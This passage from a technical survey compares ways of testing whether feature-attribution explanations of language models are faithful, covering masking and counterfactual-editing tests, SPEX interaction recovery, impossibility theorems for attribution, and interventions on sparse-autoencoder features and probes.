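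They also compared the models' internal vectors for masked and intact texts. The more words they masked, the further the vectors moved from the average of the original dataset. They conclude that these measures can meaningfully compare explanations of the same model, but not the interpretability of different models. Even comparing explanations of the same model needs care, because it assumes that the model's response to masked text shows which words it relied on in the intact text.

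### Rewriting instead of deleting

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh designed a test in which a second language model, the *editor*, rewrites the words that an attribution method marks as important, so that the text stays fluent. They argue that fluency matters particularly for models that learned to predict the next word, because these models have never had to deal with gaps.

To train an editor model, they hid between 5% and 50% of the tokens in each text and taught it to restore the original from the remaining words and the label. They then used each attribution method to rank tokens by how much they led Gemma-2b, a Google language model, to prefer its chosen label to the runner-up. They hid the top 10% of tokens and had the editor fill the gaps, given the runner-up label. If Gemma's answer didn't change, they hid another 10%, up to half the text. A more faithful method should need fewer edits to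 change the answer.

They first checked whether the edited texts were abnormal, meaning that Gemma assigned them a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. For a version of Gemma trained to follow instructions, at least 93% of the film-review sentences were abnormal when a mask or unknown-word token replaced the important words. When the words were deleted instead, between 20% and 81% of the sentences were abnormal, depending on the attribution method. With the three editors, between 1% and 11% were abnormal.

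A second version of Gemma, fine-tuned for each classification task, rated almost no texts as abnormal under any kind of replacement. The researchers take this as a sign that fine-tuning makes a model more resilient to damaged input. But they also cite evidence that fine-tuning weakens the general knowledge of language that a model needs to detect unusual text, so the low figures may mean that this version of Gemma was a poor detector.

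These are the average percentages of tokens hidden, over the three editors and 200 texts per dataset. SST-2 and IMDB contain film reviews, and AG-News contains news articles in four categories. Lower is better, and a text whose label never changed counts as 50%:

| Method | Fine-tuned: SST-2 | Fine-tuned: IMDB | Fine-tuned: AG-News | Instruction: SST-2 | Instruction: IMDB | Instruction: AG-News |
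|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 30.6 | 44.0 | 41.2 | 42.8 | 44.5 |
| Erasure | 35.2 | 33.3 | 42.6 | 41.1 | 43.2 | 43.3 |
| Gradient × input | 41.0 | 36.3 | 43.3 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 43.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.1 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 44.7 | 43.5 | 43.2 |
| KernelSHAP | 45.0 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 43.7 | 43.5 | 42.9 |
| Random choice | 45.0 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 44.6 | 45.8 | 43.1 |

Gradient norm, which measures how sensitive the output is to each token, did best on film reviews with the fine-tuned model. Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did no better there than choosing tokens at random. For the instruction-following model, all the differences were small, and no method consistently beat random choice on news.

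This result doesn't show that Integrated Gradients is generally useless. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ran it with a zero-vector baseline and only five steps from the baseline to the input, which is a rough approximation. A method can also score well on their test by finding places where a change *could* alter the answer. For example, an editor that has to replace "long" in "a long tedious film" could write "never", and the label might change even if "long" contributed nothing to the original prediction. Gradient norm measures something close to this, so a counterfactual test may favour sensitivity methods in the way that a deletion test favours deletion methods. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also acknowledge the risk that the editor may flip the label by exploiting a shortcut in the model.

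### How do we test the tests?

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh support their protocol by showing that its results are consistent. For the instruction-following model, the three editors ranked the attribution methods similarly, while the rankings from deletion and various kinds of masking had low correlations. This is a reason to distrust at least some of the masking tests, but it is weaker evidence that the editors' ranking is correct, because all three editors had the same kind of training and could share a bias.

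We can run a faithfulness test without knowing the right answer, but to check whether the test works, we need explanations that we already know to be better or worse. Zhang and colleagues had these for their colour-counting networks, and one erasure test ranked the attribution methods in an order almost unrelated to the correct one. A test that passes such a check on a small network may not be reliable for a large language model, which is the attribution generalisation problem again. Sun concludes that no single evaluation metric is enough for every task.

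### Predicting the output for unseen maskings

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency each use one damaged input per explanation. A more demanding test asks the explanation to predict the model's output for thousands of them. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, treat an explanation as a simplified formula $\hat v$ that imitates the value function, and measure its accuracy by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S \bigl[\hat v(S) - v(S)\bigr]^2}{\sum_S \bigl[v(S) - \bar v\bigr]^2}.$$

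Here $S$ runs over subsets of the words, and $\bar v$ is the average output. A perfect explanation scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

"Not very good" shows why interactions help. Let $s$ be −1 for a word that is present and +1 for a word that is missing. This formula comes close to all eight outputs in the original table:

$$\hat v = 0.075 + 0.525\,s_{\text{not}} - 0.175\,s_{\text{good}} - 0.425\,s_{\text{not}}\,s_{\text{good}}.$$

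For the whole phrase, the formula gives −0.70, and the true output is −0.80. The formula's $R^2$ is 0.97. A formula with one term for each of the three words and no interaction can reach an $R^2$ of at most 0.61. Both formulas have three terms besides the constant, so the better fit doesn't come from a longer explanation.

A long text has too many possible interactions to check one by one, so SPEX relies on most of them being negligible. It masks words in a pattern that adds many coefficients together, so that each sum usually contains at most one large coefficient. It then shifts the pattern, which reverses the signs of some coefficients, and uses the reversals to identify which set of words the large one belongs to. This step is borrowed from error-correcting codes, which recover messages from noisy signals. By the paper's approximate formula, using base-2 logarithms, 1,000 features require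 about 38,000 runs of the model.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with a small relative of BERT, and on two question-answering datasets with Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. They measured $R^2$ on 10,000 random maskings per text. On short inputs, SPEX was about as accurate as methods that check every interaction up to a certain size. On long inputs, where those methods are too slow, SPEX was up to 20% more accurate than methods that score features separately.

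Testing on unseen maskings prevents an explanation from scoring well by memorising the outputs it was fitted to, but it still only measures how the model responds to masking, and mostly to severe masking. If we choose uniformly among all subsets of 1,000 words, more than 99% of the maskings remove between 450 and 550 words. A high $R^2$ therefore mainly shows that an explanation predicts the model's responses when about half the words are missing, and it could be much less accurate when only one or two are. Kang and colleagues partly cover this case with a separate test that removes only the features an explanation ranks highest. In that test too, SPEX did better on long inputs than the methods that score each feature separately.

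They also compared the interactions with sentences that annotators had marked as necessary for the answer in HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several articles. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) says SPEX accurately describes the model's behaviour but notes a "persistent semantic gap" in this comparison, because the annotators marked a set of text without grouping it into combinations. The measure also ignores combinations. It counts the share of each interaction's sentences that the annotators marked, so a method that returned the marked sentences one at a time would get a perfect score without finding any interaction.

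### Checking an explanation with a different kind of change

A more convincing check comes from a puzzle that Kang and colleagues gave to GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model. They altered the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people on the track, which leaves no reason to pull the lever. The model still gave the wrong answer 92% of the time. Shapley values attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley".

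In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) replaced these words with synonyms. Changing "trolley" to "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words reduced the failure rate to almost zero. SPEX had learned only from maskings, so the result is evidence that its explanation also holds for a more natural kind of change.

It is a single example, and Butler and colleagues don't report replacing four other words, which would show whether any rewording of that size breaks the resemblance to the famous puzzle. The result also doesn't refute the Shapley values, which describe the average effect of hiding "trolley". Hiding a word can have a large effect even if replacing it with a synonym has none.

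### Building the changes into the definition

The definition from Madsen and colleagues, which ties faithfulness to a stated family of interventions, has two conditions:

- *Agreement*: the scores predict the effect of each intervention to within a stated margin $\xi$. If $\Delta$ is the observed change in the output and $\hat\Delta$ the change that the scores imply, then $|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$.
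- *Validity*: the model's training included such interventions, or explicitly prepared it for them.

In "not very good", removing one word at a time gives scores of −2.2 for "not", −0.6 for "good" and −0.2 for "very". With a margin of 0.1, these scores are faithful with respect to removing single words. Adding the scores for "not" and "good" predicts −2.8 for removing both, but the true figure is −0.8, so the scores are unfaithful with respect to removing pairs.

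When features are removed one at a time, the scores match the measured effects by definition, because each score is the measured effect. Agreement becomes a test only when the scores have to predict effects that weren't used to compute them, as with SPEX and the synonyms.

The validity condition is more original because it deals with the problem of damaged text by changing the model's training instead of the test. Madsen and colleagues built an eight-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, partly for this purpose. It belongs to a class of language models that learn to restore text in which anywhere from none to all of the tokens are hidden. Since gaps are a normal input for such a model, a masked token is a much safer baseline than for an ordinary next-word predictor. The paper comes from Guide Labs, which made the model, so independent tests would be valuable. The condition also excludes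 most attributions that people calculate for existing models.

### Why some scores can't predict other changes

An explanation that predicts the effects of one family of changes may not help predict the effects of another. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a large class of methods that includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP.

Suppose a model with one feature outputs 0 at the baseline, where the feature is 0, and 0.5 at the input, where the feature is 1. A complete method, whose scores add up to the difference between these outputs, has to give the feature a score of 0.5. But the output could rise steadily from 0 to 0.5 and keep rising past the input, or it could climb to 0.8 halfway and be falling by the time it reaches the input. A small increase in the feature would raise the output in the first case and lower it in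 the second. The score is 0.5 in both cases, so we can't use it to predict which will happen.

The theorem has three main conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model just adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get alone.
- The baseline includes values outside the range of changes that we are asking about.
- The possible models include ones that behave in any chosen way near the input and differently further away. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

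Now suppose we use the scores to decide between two hypotheses about how the model responds to small changes in a feature. Let *specificity* be the lowest probability of accepting the first hypothesis over all the models for which it is true, and *sensitivity* the lowest probability of rejecting it over all the models for which the second is true. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

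Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey suggest when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. It doesn't apply to simple gradients, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove always detect whether a model is sensitive to small enough changes. It is also a worst-case result, which leaves open whether attribution fails this badly on the models that training produces.

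Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance at predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Gradients and some other local methods could do better on simple tables of data, but no method did much better than chance on images. They didn't test language models. Their proof assumes features that vary continuously, although they say it extends to discrete ones with more than a few values.

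We can't use a Shapley value calculated with a padding token to predict what would happen if "tedious" became "slow". Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what we want to know and then running the model on the relevant cases. Here, that means replacing "tedious" with "slow" and checking whether the label changes. In their view, a simple procedure of this kind can outperform complicated attribution methods.

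The preprint *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. Its proof starts from the Rashomon effect, in which equally accurate models can rely on different features. But if two models do rely on different words, faithful rankings of their features should differ, so the result is less of an obstacle to explaining one particular model.

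### Changing features inside a model

Every test so far changes the input, but researchers can also change a model's internal activations while it runs. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) does this with GPT-2 Small. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites an internal vector as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise.

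Xie and Al-Moubayed trained probes to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the probe's answer. They then slightly increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how far its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. For 116 features, they compared the scores with the size of the effect (importance) and with whether it was positive or negative (direction). The numbers are rank correlations, and an asterisk marks those that remained significant after a correction for multiple tests:

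| Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, SHAP | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear probe, the probe's own weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Neural probe, SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Neural probe, Integrated Gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |

The scores were modestly related to how much each feature mattered but not clearly related to the direction in which it pushed the output. On the neural probe, SHAP and the two gradient-based methods agreed much better with one another, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods cannot replace an intervention, which seems right.

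Averaging would explain the failure on direction, at least for the linear probe, whose weights predicted direction much better than the SHAP values calculated from them. Each score in the table is an average over 2,000 reviews. For this probe, a feature's average SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its mean activation in those reviews and its mean activation in 100 background reviews. Both sets are random samples of the same dataset, so that difference is mostly noise, and its sign is close to arbitrary. SHAP values for individual reviews did a little better, with an average correlation of 0.144 among the active features.

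The design is also mismatched, because SHAP explained the probe while the interventions measured effects on GPT-2's own next-word preference. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this deliberately, to test whether GPT-2 itself uses the features. But the probe and GPT-2 may use them differently, so a perfectly faithful explanation of the probe could fail this test.

In a further experiment, they added a clause with a clear sentiment to neutral sentences, or removed the only sentiment word from others, and checked whether the scores identified the features whose activation had changed. SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time after an addition but only 52% of the time after a removal. Guessing would give 50%. They suggest that removing a word changes many features slightly, making each change hard to detect.

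### Does the model combine words as a tree does?

Suppose an explanation predicts the model's output whenever we mask words, substitute synonyms or rewrite the sentence. We would then know how the model responds to those changes, but not how it combines the words, since Hao's counting and automaton networks gave identical answers by different means.

The classifier for "not very good" could combine "very" with "good" to get 1.4, then apply "not" to get −0.8. Or it could look up the answer in a stored list of the eight possible inputs. Scores and tests based on removing words can't distinguish these two versions, because both produce the same eight outputs.

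To tell the two models apart, we have to intervene between the input and the output. We leave all three words in place but replace the intermediate result for "very good" with the one for "good", which is 1. In the step-by-step model, the output should change from −0.8 to −0.6, its usual value for "not good". The other model has no such intermediate result to replace.

Nobody can point to where a real language model stores "very good", so researchers have to look for it. They could start with a probe that reads a syntactic relation from the model's internal vectors. They could then edit the vectors until the probe's reading changes and check whether the output changes too. For example, the model might be given "she saw the man with the telescope" and asked who had the telescope. If researchers edit the vectors so that the probe attaches "telescope" to "man" instead of "saw", a model that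 uses this information should change its answer from the woman to the man. If the answer stays the same, the probe may have found information that the model stores but doesn't use for this question.

A related approach, *amnesic probing*, tries to erase a property from the vectors and checks whether the model's predictions change. Madsen and colleagues say it prevents some of the false discoveries of ordinary probing but doesn't close the gap between the information present and the information the model uses. If erasing syntax also erases some word meanings or word order, worse predictions don't show that the model needed the syntax. Researchers should therefore compare the edit with random edits of the same size, and check that the model still answers questions that don't depend on the attachment. A specific switch from one reading to the other is better evidence than a general loss of accuracy,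 because random damage is unlikely to cause such a switch.

Such an experiment could also test an attribution method without treating a syntax tree as the correct answer. If an edit reliably switches the model from reading "telescope" with "saw" to reading it with "man", we have two versions of the same computation that differ in a known way. We could calculate the interactions in both, keeping the edit in place for every masked input in the edited version. If the method shows how the model combines words, the edit should weaken the interaction between "telescope" and "saw" and strengthen the one between "telescope" and "man".
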